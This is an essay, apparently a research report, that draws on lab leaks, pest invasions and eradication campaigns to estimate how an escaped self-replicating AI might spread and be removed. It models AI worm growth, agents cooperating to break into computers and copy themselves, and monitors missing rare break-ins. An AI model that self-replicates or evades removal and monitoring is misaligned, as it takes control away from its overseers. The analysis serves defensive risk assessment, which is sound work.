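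Beresheet crashed on the Moon in April 2019 with tardigrades aboard. Traspas and Burchell's *Tardigrade Survival Limits in High-Speed Impacts* found that tardigrades can survive impacts of up to 0.9 kilometres a second. Whether or not any survived the crash, they can't colonise the Moon, because they need liquid water, oxygen and food to become active again (University of Arizona, *Could Tardigrades Have Colonized the Moon?*, 2024). Their reproduction number there is zero, so the complete failure of the review did no biological harm.

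Penalties may do little to prevent this kind of shortcut. In 2018 Swarm Technologies launched four small satellites after US regulators refused it a licence. It paid a $900,000 fine and raised $25 million from investors a few weeks later. The Space Review notes that the funding depended on the launch.

Microbes from Earth quickly colonised a grain from the asteroid Ryugu. Japan's Hayabusa2 spacecraft brought the grain back in a sealed container, and the Japanese space agency, JAXA, sent it to Britain under nitrogen. Researchers there took it out of the nitrogen, set it in resin and polished it. *Rapid colonization of a space-returned Ryugu sample by terrestrial microorganisms* (Genge, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes the microbes they then saw under the microscope.

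| Date | Event | Rods and filaments seen |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2022 | Researchers remove the grain from nitrogen and scan it with X-rays | None |
| 3–4 November 2022 | They set it in resin and polish it | Not counted |
| 11 November 2022 | First microscope survey | 11 |
| 30 November 2022 | Second survey | 147 |
| 14 January 2023 | Third survey | 36 |

The number of filaments grew from 11 to 147 in 19 days, doubling about every five days. This rise and the fall in their number are the best evidence that they were living microbes from Earth, because fossils or stray fibres wouldn't multiply. The team identified them by shape and numbers, without sequencing any DNA, and the X-ray scan could have missed the smallest filaments.

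JAXA agreed that the contamination had happened in the researchers' laboratory, and said that routine tests of its own clean chamber had produced no microbial colonies. Careful handling had protected the grain for years, until the researchers opened it. If the same lapse happened with a Martian sample, scientists could mistake contamination for Martian life, and a Martian organism could escape.

### Smallpox in Birmingham

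The last known natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, developed the disease. She worked one floor above a laboratory that held the virus. She died on 11 September.

*Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) records that 13 days passed between the first patient's initial symptoms and her diagnosis. One doctor had mistaken the rash for a drug reaction. Health officials then traced, isolated and vaccinated her contacts. Her mother caught a mild case despite vaccination and recovered. Nobody else is known to have caught the escaped virus, which stopped spreading largely because doctors had a good vaccine and could recognise the disease.

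Shooter's team suspected the laboratory but could not establish how the virus reached Parker, and a court dismissed a prosecution of the university. WHYY's *The tragic case of smallpox's final victim* goes further than the official record by blaming an air duct and the negligence of Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory. It also reports, plausibly, that Bedson hurried to finish his experiments because he had learned that his laboratory would close at the end of 1978, even though World Health Organization inspectors had warned that the facilities were outdated and potentially unsafe.

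There had also been earlier warnings. In 1966 an outbreak of 73 cases apparently began with another photographer in Parker's department. In 1973 two people died of smallpox that came from a London laboratory, and a public inquiry recommended safety improvements. Britain's Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group still recommended approving the Birmingham laboratory. Four of the six members of Shooter's investigation belonged to that group, so they were partly reviewing their own group's decision.

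Smallpox virus escaped from British laboratories twice between 1973 and 1978, which is enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate. Even if 100 British laboratories had held the virus throughout those six years, far more than actually did, the rate would be one escape per 300 laboratory-years. An annual risk of one in 300 per laboratory is more than 3,000 times the one-in-a-million limit that Europe sets for a whole mission returning Martian samples. Counting over a period that begins and ends with an escape exaggerates the rate, but not by a factor of thousands.

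A smallpox escape was also unusually easy to notice, because by 1978 any case was alarming. If a laboratory released a common winter virus, the first patient would look like everyone else with a cough. Some escapes may therefore go unnoticed, so the recorded number is a minimum.

### Foot-and-mouth at Pirbright

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on two farms near Pirbright in southern England. The strain was not thought to be circulating in nature. A government-funded research institute and a neighbouring vaccine factory run by the company Merial had both been using it.

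*Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) reports that inspectors found nothing wrong with the air filters or other major safety features inside the laboratories. The virus most likely escaped through the drains. Both facilities disinfected their liquid waste and sent it through old pipes to a shared treatment plant, where caustic soda was supposed to kill any remaining virus. The pipes leaked, so some waste escaped before it reached the plant.

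The waste was designed to pass through two treatments, but virus that leaked from the pipe had passed through only one, and the reviewers doubted that Merial's disinfection was fully effective. The research institute used small amounts of virus, whereas Merial grew it in 6,000-litre batches. If one batch held a million billion virus particles and the disinfectant killed all but one in a billion, a million live particles would still enter the pipe.

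Merial's site director knew that the waste probably contained live virus, but the biological safety officer at the institute, which managed the treatment plant, apparently did not. Everyone involved knew that the pipes were old. The institute, Merial and the environment and farming department, Defra, had discussed replacing them for several years, but nobody had provided the money. Defra licensed and inspected the site but also paid for about 65% of the institute's work, so a strict inspection could have left Defra with a bill.

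Spratt's reconstruction is likely but unproven. The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) confirms that live virus could enter the drains. Vehicles used by contractors working above them may then have carried contaminated soil to the first farm. Genetic sequencing could not show which facility the virus came from, because the outbreak strain differed from Merial's virus at five positions and from the institute's at six.

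### Measuring what gets through a border

Border agencies can directly measure how often their checks miss prohibited items, whereas laboratories usually learn about a leak when someone falls ill. Officers randomly select passengers who have cleared every check, search their bags completely and count the prohibited items they find. They can do the same with cargo. Australia and New Zealand both run such surveys.

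In a hypothetical survey, officers search 2,000 cleared passengers and find that 30 are carrying something prohibited. The leakage rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0–2.1%. If five million passengers arrive in a year, about 75,000 get through with a prohibited item.

Officers can combine the survey with their seizures to estimate the share of carriers they stop. Suppose the ordinary checks caught 125,000 passengers that year. Then there were 200,000 carriers in all, and the border stopped 62.5% of them. More than a third of carriers got through, even though 98.5% of passengers left the airport with nothing prohibited. New Zealand has used 98.5% compliance as its target for air passengers. That target is reasonable for fruit and muddy boots, most of which carry no serious pest, but it would be far too low for a replicator that needs to get through only once.

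The method has two limits. Officers miss things even in a full search, so if they find nine items in ten, the true leakage is about 11% higher than the survey suggests. Random samples also tend to miss rare events. An AI developer could have people read a random sample of the agent runs its monitors had passed, which would be a good check on common failures. But if break-ins happen about once in 47,000 runs, as Anthropic's review suggested, a sample of 2,000 would almost certainly contain none.

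### The screwworm barrier

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals. A female lays eggs in a wound, and an untreated animal can die. The United States got rid of the fly in the 1960s with the help of sterile flies. Factories rear them in huge numbers and sterilise them with radiation, and aircraft release them. Females usually mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring.

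The United States and its neighbours then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America, and by 2006 Panama was free of it too. A factory there kept releasing sterile flies over the Darién, the forested region next to Colombia, to stop flies from South America moving north. The barrier could be short because the isthmus is narrow.

The reproduction number explains both why this worked and how it could collapse. If W wild males compete equally with S sterile ones, a female's chance of a fertile mating is W/(W + S). The fly's reproduction number becomes:

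R = R₀ × W/(W + S)

R₀ is the value of R with no sterile flies. If R₀ is 5 and planes keep 900 sterile males in an area with 100 wild ones, R is 0.5 and the wild population shrinks. With 300 wild males and the same releases, R is 1.25 and the population grows. The tipping point is 225 wild males. In practice, sterile males compete less well than wild ones, so the tipping point would be lower.

A barrier like this, like any defence with a fixed capacity, can look perfect for years and then fail quickly. For example, a team that can delete 100 copies of an AI worm a day falls behind once more than 100 new copies appear a day.

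Panama's recorded screwworm cases rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500 in 2023. The fly spread north through Central America and reached southern Mexico in late 2024. Officials have blamed several changes, including new farms in the barrier region and more movement of cattle, some of it illegal. Infested cattle are a particular problem because a truck can carry larvae past the sterile flies in a day.

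The United States reported the first case of its current screwworm outbreak on 3 June 2026, according to *New World screwworm in Texas* (Kite, 2026). The later figures come from *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations* (Kite, 2026) and *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas* (Texas Business Brief, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed US cases so far | Source |
|---|---|---|
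| 3 June | 1 | Kite |
| 22 June | 15 | Kite |
| 12 November | 128 | Kite |
| 4 December | 218 | Texas Business Brief |

Of the 218 animals, 163 were in Texas, 46 in New Mexico and nine in Arizona. Texas confirmed 13 cases in one week of November, 24 in the next and 37 in the week ending 4 December. Some of the rise may come from ranchers looking harder, but if the share of cases they find has stayed the same, R in Texas is above 1.

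All or part of 50 Texas counties are now in restricted zones, which animals generally can't leave without inspection and treatment. The United States, which used to import more than a million Mexican cattle a year, also closed its border to them. Four crossings have reopened, none in Texas. One entomologist estimates the fly could cost the state's cattle industry $1.8 billion.

The sterile-fly factories in Texas and southern Mexico closed as the fly retreated, leaving Panama's as the main supplier. Its output was enough for a short barrier but is far too small for a front that now runs through several countries. The US Department of Agriculture is expanding production again, but the fly is still spreading.

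### Why the failures happened

Most of these failures have more than one cause, but four kinds recur.

| Cause | How it worked | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Shared failures | One fault defeats several safeguards, or exposes several users at once | Pirbright's drains |
| Human shortcuts | Someone skips a step to solve a more immediate problem | Curiosity's drill bits, Beresheet's tardigrades |
| Pressure to proceed | A deadline makes stopping seem worse than the risk | Apollo 11, possibly Birmingham |
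| Cuts after success | Spare capacity looks wasteful while nothing is going wrong | Screwworm factories |

Pirbright was also short of money, though not because of an earlier success. Multiplying the failure rates of its two treatments would not have accounted for the leaking pipe between them.

Shortcuts are hard to prevent because they often make sense to the person taking them. Curiosity's engineers, for example, took one to protect the rover's ability to do its job.

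A barrier that works can still lose funding, because each year without an outbreak makes its cost harder to defend. A sensible budget would depend on how much damage a breach could do and how long it would take to rebuild the factories, since recent case numbers are a poor guide to either.

Engineering estimates of containment tend to focus on broken seals and failed filters, but waived rules can add far more risk. A container might have a one-in-a-million chance of leaking. If there is also a 1 in 100 chance that managers waive a rule, and a 1 in 100 chance that the waiver leads to a release, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. Halving the chance of a waiver would nearly halve that risk, while making the seal ten times better would barely change it.

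Investigators look for ignored warnings after an accident and usually find some, because any ageing laboratory has a list of overdue repairs. Many laboratories with similar lists never release anything, so organisations need to know which warnings deserve a shutdown. To find out, researchers would have to follow up the inspections that found serious faults and count how many of those sites later leaked.

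## When does one escape become an invasion?

Most introduced populations die out within a few generations, according to *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, which gives an establishment rate of about 10% for invasive weeds. Planned releases by conservationists and pest-control scientists succeed only about 30% of the time on average, even though they choose their release sites carefully.

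An escaped AI system could fail just as easily, for instance if its first copy landed on a computer that the owner wiped the next day. But the chance that at least one escape succeeds rises quickly with the number of escapes.

### Dying out by bad luck

A population can die out even when its reproduction number, R, is above 1, because R is an average. If R is 1.5, one copy may make six others while another makes none because someone deletes it first. If the first few copies make none, the population dies out.

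The simplest model assumes that a running copy has a fixed chance of copying itself in any hour and a fixed chance of being removed. At R = 1.5, a copy's next event is replication 60% of the time and removal 40% of the time. The number of new copies it makes before it is removed follows a geometric distribution, so 40% of copies make none, 24% make one, 14% make two, and so on.

Let q be the chance that a single copy's line eventually dies out. With probability 1/(1 + R), removal comes first and the line ends. Otherwise there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q². So:

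q = 1/(1 + R) + R/(1 + R) × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = 1/R, and the smaller one is the probability of dying out. When R is above 1, a single escape dies out with probability 1/R. The chance that at least one of n independent escapes founds a lasting population is 1 − (1/R)ⁿ.

| R | One escape succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds | Escapes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
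| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |
| 1.1 | 9% | 61% | 32 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 98% | 8 |
| 2 | 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 5 | 80% | Over 99.9% | 2 |

Luck is likely to help defenders only while there are few copies. Once a population with an R of 1.5 reaches 20 copies, the chance that all of the copies' lines die out is about 1 in 3,300.

An escape is less likely to succeed if some copies reproduce far more than others. Suppose nine copies in ten land on well-defended networks and make no further copies, while the tenth finds an unprotected network and makes 15. R is still 1.5, but one escape now succeeds only about 6% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten escapes succeeds is 47% instead of 98%.

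The 98% figure also assumes that the escapes succeed or fail independently. If all ten copies rely on the same flaw, and there is an even chance that a software update has just closed it, the figure falls to 49%.

### How many founders it takes

Propagule pressure is how many individuals arrive and how often. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 56 studies of its effect on plants, invertebrates and vertebrates. Larger introductions established more often in every subset of the data. The effect was about as strong in small field experiments as in worldwide surveys, although critics had suspected that it came mainly from a few much-studied places, such as New Zealand with its imported birds.

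In the experiments that reported raw results, each tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11, with a 95% range of 7 to 18.5. If ten founders succeeded one time in five, a hundred would succeed almost three times in four. The number of founders mattered most between 10 and 100. Cassey and colleagues concluded that border agencies need to cut releases to single figures to be fairly confident that a species won't establish itself, and that some risk remains even then.

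That advice may be too lenient for AI. Suppose an animal needs 30 founders for an even chance of success. If each founder's line survived or failed independently, R would be only about 1.02. Many species probably need many founders for a different reason, such as that founders depend on one another for mates or that one cold winter can kill them all. A program that copies itself needs no mate, so a handful of escapes could be enough.

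A steady supply of arrivals can maintain a population that can't sustain itself, as with the agents on OpenAI's message board. Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*, compares the supply to a tap that officials can turn off to manage such a species. If ten AI copies escaped every week, and every copy lived for one week and made an average of 0.9 others, the population would settle at about 100. Defenders might think it had established itself, but it would die out once the escapes stopped.

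### The tens rule

For a long time, the standard rule of thumb was the "tens rule". In Pearson's version, about 10% of arriving species survive in the wild, 10% of those form lasting populations, and 10% of those become pests. About one arriving species in a thousand would become a pest.

Later studies found much higher rates for many groups. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) examined freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between the two continents. About half of the introduced species became established, and about half of those spread. At those rates, one introduced species in four becomes invasive, compared with one in a hundred if the rate at each step were 10%.

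The rule also fits plants poorly. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) reports that the rule came from small groups of species in Britain and Australia, and tests it with data on 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive ones. *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from their research centre, NE CASC, puts the average share of established plants that become invasive at 17–25%. The share ranged from 7.2% on some mainlands to 33% on tropical islands.

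Time also makes a large difference. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, studied 7,866 ornamental plants grown in Hawaii. Only 5.3% had established themselves in the wild, but the figure was 31% among the 815 species that had been there for more than 80 years, compared with about 2.4% among the rest. Some of the older plants may have been easier to grow or more widely planted, but many of the newer ones have probably not had time to spread.

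Missing records probably bias the estimates the other way, making success look more common in historical lists than it is. A plant that dies in its first winter may leave no trace, while a pest attracts attention. The true rates are uncertain but clearly differ between groups and places.

The tens rule is a poor guide to how many AI escapes would fail, because it counts species rather than arrivals, and a species may have arrived hundreds of times before it succeeded once. The closest AI equivalent of a species would be a design, meaning a particular model and the software around it. Even if only one design in a thousand could establish itself, that design might succeed on its second or third escape.

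### Quiet periods before rapid spread

Some introduced species stay rare for decades and then spread quickly. Biologists call this early period a lag phase. Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024), in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, used dated museum specimens to reconstruct more than 5,700 plant invasions in nine regions. They found lags in 35% of the invasions, averaging 40 years. The longest was 320 years, for the sycamore maple, which botanists first recorded in Britain in 1613.

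Many of the lags reported in earlier studies were statistical errors. Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens, in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*, reanalysed two sets of specimens with a better method. The share of plants found to have a lag fell from 95% to 28% in one set and from 77% to 40% in the other. Even the better method identified a lag for a coastal plant in Australia, although the collection sites suggest it was already spreading rapidly across the continent.

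Ordinary exponential growth can look like a lag to someone who can't see small numbers. Suppose an AI worm doubles every three days and security companies notice it only when 10,000 copies are running. They would see nothing for 40 days, and the worm would reach a million copies 20 days later, even though its growth rate never changed. If they took 11 days to respond after noticing it, as OpenAI did in July, there would be about 13 times as many copies when they acted as when they noticed.

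Real lags end when something raises R. In Robeck and colleagues' study, nearly all the plants with a lag grew in a different range of climates after it. Their seeds may have reached somewhere that suited them, although changes in where botanists collected could also explain this. For an AI replicator, the change might be a newly published software flaw or a better open-weight model. A copy of the weights can sit on a disk for years without running, much as a seed lies in soil, so a failed escape could become dangerous later if someone or something restarted the copy.

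### When individuals need each other

In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in water containing silver survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now use the term Allee effect when individuals do worse in a small or sparse population. If the effect is strong, the population shrinks when it is below a threshold and grows when it is above it.

Scientists have measured this threshold for the gypsy moth, a forest pest in the United States whose females can't fly. When moths are scarce, many females never find a mate. *Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation* (Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues, 2007) looked for the density at which a local population was equally likely to replace itself or to shrink by the next year. The data came from a government programme that sets 130,000–150,000 scented traps a year to catch males.

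The threshold was 2.2 moths per trap in Wisconsin and 20.7 in West Virginia, Virginia and North Carolina. In Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, populations usually failed to replace themselves at any density, so the researchers couldn't find a threshold. In all three regions, the moth spread more slowly in years when the Allee effect was stronger. Each comparison used only a few years of data, but the agreement between regions makes chance an unlikely explanation.

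Tobin and colleagues note that species that reproduce without mating could be considerably more invasive, because a lone individual doesn't need to find a mate. A self-copying program can also reproduce alone, but AI agents might still depend on each other if breaking into new computers took more skill or effort than one agent could provide.

### A population threshold for AI agents

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of N agents that tries to add members by breaking into computers, stealing access to hosted models, or recruiting agents that are already running. Some agents are lost in each period, for example because defenders shut them down.

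If the agents work alone, whether the population grows does not depend on its size. Let s be the chance that an agent's attempt succeeds, κ the average number of agents it then adds, and μ the share of agents lost during one attempt. The population grows only if κs is greater than μ, or equivalently, if R = κs/μ is above 1.

In the cooperative version, the whole population makes one joint attempt. Larger groups can search more possible routes into a computer, so their chance of success, p(N), is higher:

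p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents that someone has already tested, and β measures how much extra agents help. If the attempt succeeds, every agent adds κ new ones on average. The population therefore grows when p(N) is above μ/κ, and the threshold is:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the paper's main example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a 10% success rate. The population needs 20% to grow, so the result looks reassuring. Each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4% (β = 0.035), but a group of more than about 463 agents would still exceed 20% and grow.

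All of these numbers are illustrative, and the threshold is very sensitive to them. Changing one input at a time in the same formula gives:

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 463 agents |
| The 16 agents succeed 15% of the time | 90 |
| Defenders remove a quarter more agents in each period | About 2,900 |
| β is 0.025 | About 1,800 |
| β is 0.069 | 88 |

The two alternative values of β come from Crawley and Tanaka's fits to published results for one, four and sixteen agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Each fit uses three points, and the test doesn't involve adding agents, so a developer can't yet use the formula to judge whether 500 agents are safe. But the example shows why a clean test of 16 agents is weak evidence about thousands. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published data on cooperation in security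 tasks stop at 16.

The most questionable assumption is that one success lets every agent add new agents. This might be true if the group stole a password that opened thousands of computers. But if each success opened five computers regardless of the group's size, a larger group would lose more agents without gaining many more, and its growth would slow as it expanded.

The main version also assumes that new computers never run short and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka tested some other assumptions about how well agents cooperate. When large groups were hard enough to coordinate, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 agents grew. When the benefit of extra agents levelled off and β was below about 0.026, every population shrank.

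Some agents may have no threshold. In Palisade's experiment, agents working alone broke into easy targets and copied themselves. Cooperation would matter more against targets too well defended for one agent. The practical proposal is to increase the number of agents gradually in a controlled environment, measure how their success changes, and repeat the tests for each new model. These tests are sensible even if the exact formula is wrong, because they would show how much cooperation helps.

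### What doubling every three days would mean

Anthropic's researchers expected a replicator built on small models to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in 30 days and about a million in 60. After 99 days there would be 8.6 billion copies, more than one for every person on Earth, so something would have to stop the growth before then.

One limit is the supply of computers with enough memory and a flaw the replicator can use. In *The spread of non‐native species*, Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues (2025) describe the usual pattern for living invaders as a slow start, rapid expansion, and then a slowdown as suitable habitat fills up. In the standard equation, growth slows in proportion to the share of habitat already occupied. With 100,000 suitable computers, the limit would barely matter at day 30, when the replicator would have about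 1,014 copies instead of the 1,024 it would have without this limit. By day 60, it would have about 91,000 instead of a million.

Defenders can also stop the growth by removing copies. If the three-day doubling time assumes no removals, each copy makes a new one about every 4.3 days on average, so defenders need to remove copies faster than that on average to bring R below 1. The table starts with one copy and assumes an unlimited supply of computers.

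| Average time until removal | R | Average number of copies on day 60 | Chance that the line lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | No limit | 1,048,576 | 100% |
| 10 days | 2.3 | About 2,600 | 57% |
| 5 days | 1.2 | About 6 | 13% |
| 4 days | 0.9 | Fewer than 1 | 0% |

Cutting the removal time from ten days to five reduces the average population by a factor of about 400. This large benefit from faster detection depends on the doubling time being right, and growth rates measured in one place often don't hold elsewhere. Haubrock and colleagues report, for example, that house sparrows spread through Australia at rates from 6 to more than 100 kilometres a year.

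Nobody has measured how long it takes to remove an AI replicator, how unevenly its copies would reproduce outside a laboratory, or how a group's size affects its success at adding new agents. The number of escapes is also unknown. The recorded number of founders is zero because none of the 2026 breakouts is known to have left a working copy outside, but the record covers only escapes that someone noticed and disclosed.

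Existing malware could provide a first estimate of how long an escaped AI agent would survive. Criminals already install hidden programs that mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, and Crawley and Tanaka cite this as a precedent for agents stealing computing power. Security companies could work out how long these programs usually run before someone removes them. An AI agent might last longer if it could recognise that someone was looking for it, or be removed sooner if running a model slowed the computer enough for its owner to notice.

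## How often does eradication succeed?

About 88% of completed attempts to clear invasive mammals and birds from islands have succeeded. Campaigns against insects, weeds and plant diseases have succeeded less often, with estimates ranging from about half to nearly four-fifths. These rates come mostly from populations that people thought they could eradicate, and success is much rarer once a population has spread widely.

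If an escaped AI system established itself, defenders would have to choose between removing every copy and limiting the number of copies indefinitely. Pest managers have faced this choice for more than a century.

### The record

Three studies have compiled data on large numbers of eradication campaigns. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) counted attempts on 998 islands, more than half of them against rats. *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2013) covered campaigns against insects and their relatives in 91 countries. *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) examined campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases.

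| Study | Period | Campaigns | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatz and colleagues | 1872–2019 | 1,550 | 1,081 | 146 | 88% |
| Tobin and colleagues | 1890–2010 | 672 | 395 | 110 | 78% |
| Pluess and colleagues | 1914–2009 | 136 | 66 | 70 | 49% |

Much of the difference between the last two comes from how the researchers treated unfinished campaigns. Pluess and colleagues counted them as failures, while Tobin and colleagues left out 167 programmes that were still running or had an unknown outcome. Counting those 167 as failures lowers the insect rate from 78% to 59%.

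The island figure leaves out 167 campaigns in which people cleared an island but the animals later came back, more than the number of outright failures. With these included, 1,081 of 1,394 completed campaigns, or 78%, left an island that was still clear when the researchers compiled the data. For rats the share was 72%.

The effect of an infestation's size is clearest for weeds. In a chapter of Veitch and Clout's *Turning the Tide* (2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn examined California's attempts to eradicate 53 infestations of 18 harmful weeds.

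| Infested area (hectares) | Infestations | Eradicated | Average work, eradicated | Average work so far, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 15 | 13 | 63 hours | 174 hours |
| 0.1–1 | 7 | 3 | 180 hours | 277 hours |
| 1.1–100 | 14 | 5 | 1,496 hours | 1,577 hours |
| 101–1,000 | 13 | 3 | 1,845 hours | 17,194 hours |
| Over 1,000 | 4 | 0 | None finished | 42,751 hours |

Some of the unfinished projects may have succeeded later, and large projects take longer, so the table probably exaggerates the decline. But it also makes eradicating large infestations look easier than it was. In each of the three successes above 100 hectares, the weeds were so scattered that crews had to treat less than one hectare. California had not eradicated any infestation that was both large and dense.

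### Why the rates are probably too high

Agencies rarely attempt hopeless cases, so even an accurate record of their success rate is a poor forecast for an infestation that wasn't selected this way. Suppose a country has 40 small infestations, each with a 90% chance of eradication, and 60 large ones, each with a 10% chance. If it tackles all the small ones and only ten of the large ones, it should succeed in 37 of 50 attempts, or 74%. If it tackled all 100, the expected rate would be 42%.

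Failures also tend to go unreported. Spatz and colleagues acknowledge this but expect their overall success rate to be robust. That seems right for islands, since the rate would fall only from 88% to 79% even if they had missed as many failures as they found. The same correction would cut the insect rate from 78% to 64%. The ecologist Daniel Simberloff has argued that failures can instead be overrepresented, because spectacular failures attract more publicity than quiet successes.

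Some recorded successes may owe little to the campaign. Most introduced populations die out on their own, so an agency that sprays every new patch of weeds will get credit for eradicating some patches that would have vanished anyway. This bias is strongest for the smallest infestations, which have the highest success rates.

The 88% figure also reflects decades of practice with the same few species. By 2002, New Zealand's conservationists were clearing brown rats from islands more than a thousand times larger than the first ones they cleared about 40 years earlier. Nobody has yet had to eradicate an AI replicator, and defenders' closest experience is cleaning up ordinary malware.

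### What eradication requires

Clout and Veitch open *Turning the Tide* with a widely accepted list of conditions for eradication. People must remove the organisms faster than they reproduce, put every individual at risk, prevent new arrivals, and plan and pay for the work until it is finished. Panetta and Timmins, in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, make the first condition stricter: removal has to outpace growth at every population density, including very low ones.

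The strict version matters because the last survivors are often the hardest to catch and the quickest to breed. Suppose an island is crowded with rats and short of food. Each year traps kill 80% of them and the survivors double, so the population shrinks to 40% of its previous size. Once only a few hundred rats remain, most of them avoid traps, and there is plenty to eat. The same traps now kill only half of them each year and the survivors triple, so the population grows by 50% a year.

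Finding the last few individuals is therefore a large part of the work. Tobin and colleagues found that the odds of success were about eight times higher for insects that are easy to detect, with a 95% range of roughly 4 to 17. Programmes against moths and butterflies succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 59% for beetles, many of which feed hidden inside wood. Scented traps can also catch some moths, including the gypsy moth.

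It is hard to put every individual at risk when some are dormant. Herbicide kills a growing weed but not the seeds buried beneath it, so crews must return until the last seed has sprouted or died. Australia took 39 years to eradicate bitterweed, a North American plant that occupied one site of about 50 hectares and a few patches nearby. A search for running AI programs would likewise miss saved copies of the weights.

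New arrivals can undo a complete eradication, as happened when rats returned to cleared islands and the screwworm returned to Texas. Keeping a pest out therefore requires permanent border checks, which someone has to fund after the pest has gone.

The campaign against witchweed, a crop parasite, shows why funding has to last. Over 45 years, the United States spent more than $250 million and reduced its infestation in the Carolinas from 20,000 square kilometres to 28. Witchweed had still not been eradicated, and the remaining plants could have spread again if the funding had stopped.

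Agencies also need the legal power to act. In Italy, animal-rights campaigners stopped officials from eradicating a small new population of grey squirrels. Clout and Veitch argue that the years of control that follow will kill more squirrels than eradication would have.

### Henderson Island's rats

Killing almost all of a population may achieve little. If an island has 50,000 rats and poison kills 99.9% of them, 50 survive. If their numbers then grow tenfold a year, the population returns to 50,000 in three years. A poison that killed 99.99% would leave five rats, which would take only one year longer to recover, unless they died out by chance.

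For a 95% chance of leaving no survivors, each rat's chance of surviving would have to be about one in a million, assuming that the rats live or die independently. Europe sets the same figure for the escape of a Martian particle, but the figure for rats comes from the size of their population.

An attempt to eradicate rats failed on Henderson, a remote tropical island of 43 square kilometres in the South Pacific. In August 2011 the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British charity, used helicopters to drop 75 tonnes of poisoned bait there, at a cost of about £1.5 million. Staff stayed for three months and saw no rats. In March 2012 a visitor saw one, and the population later recovered to between 50,000 and 100,000.

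Amos, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!*, worked out what had gone wrong. Each of the three likely explanations called for a different response. If new rats had arrived by boat, the island needed better border checks. If the survivors were resistant, the charity needed a different poison. If ordinary rats had missed the bait, it needed a better way to deliver it.

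The researchers compared DNA from 50 Henderson rats caught before the operation with DNA from 83 caught afterwards. The later rats descended from the earlier ones and did not come from Pitcairn, the nearest likely source, about 200 kilometres away. To test for resistance, they fed measured doses of poison to 50 captured rats. Every rat given at least 0.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight died. An average rat would get that dose from half a pellet, and the helicopters had dropped hundreds of pellets per rat.

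So the survivors had probably never found a pellet, or had preferred other food. Their DNA also gave an estimate of their number, because when only a few animals survive, some gene variants become more common and others rarer by chance, and the size of this shift depends on how many survived. Amos and colleagues estimated a breeding population of about 50, give or take 30, which they converted to a total of 60–80 rats. That range is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the first estimate, but the conclusion that roughly 99.9% of the rats had died is sound.

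Independent reviewers found no fault with how the charity had carried out the operation. Timing was still a problem, because poison works best when rats are hungry and a tropical island may have food all year. The team also had to book its ship and helicopters months before it could know how much food there would be. Rat eradications fail more often in the tropics, and where there are land crabs and coconut palms, according to *Climate oscillation and the invasion of alien species influence the oceanic distribution of seabirds*.

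A team that can stay on an island has a better chance of correcting its mistakes. On Ilha do Meio, a small Brazilian island with a record density of rats, researchers put out poison, monitored the survivors and adjusted their methods. *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population of record density* reports that they cleared the island of rats within five months for $3,300 a hectare. The Henderson operation cost about £350 a hectare, but keeping a ship and helicopters there to search for survivors would have cost far more.

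### South Georgia's rats

South Georgia, a British territory near Antarctica, is the largest island that people have cleared of rodents. Sealers and whalers had brought rats and mice, which ate the eggs and chicks of ground-nesting birds. Officials declared the island free of rodents in May 2018, after baiting in 2011, 2013 and 2015. A small charity, the South Georgia Heritage Trust, raised the £10 million needed, according to *Eradication Projects / Rats & Mice*, published by the island's government (GSGSSI).

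New Atlas' *South Georgia island declared rodent-free after 200 years* reports that the operation covered 1,087 square kilometres, more than eight times as much as any earlier one, and used over 300 tonnes of bait. This was possible because glaciers that reach the sea divide the coast into separate areas, and rats can't cross them. Martin and Richardson's *Rodent eradication scaled up* explains that the team could clear one group of areas, wait to see whether the method had worked, and raise money for the next. Most of the glaciers are shrinking quickly, so a later campaign might have had to treat much larger areas at once.

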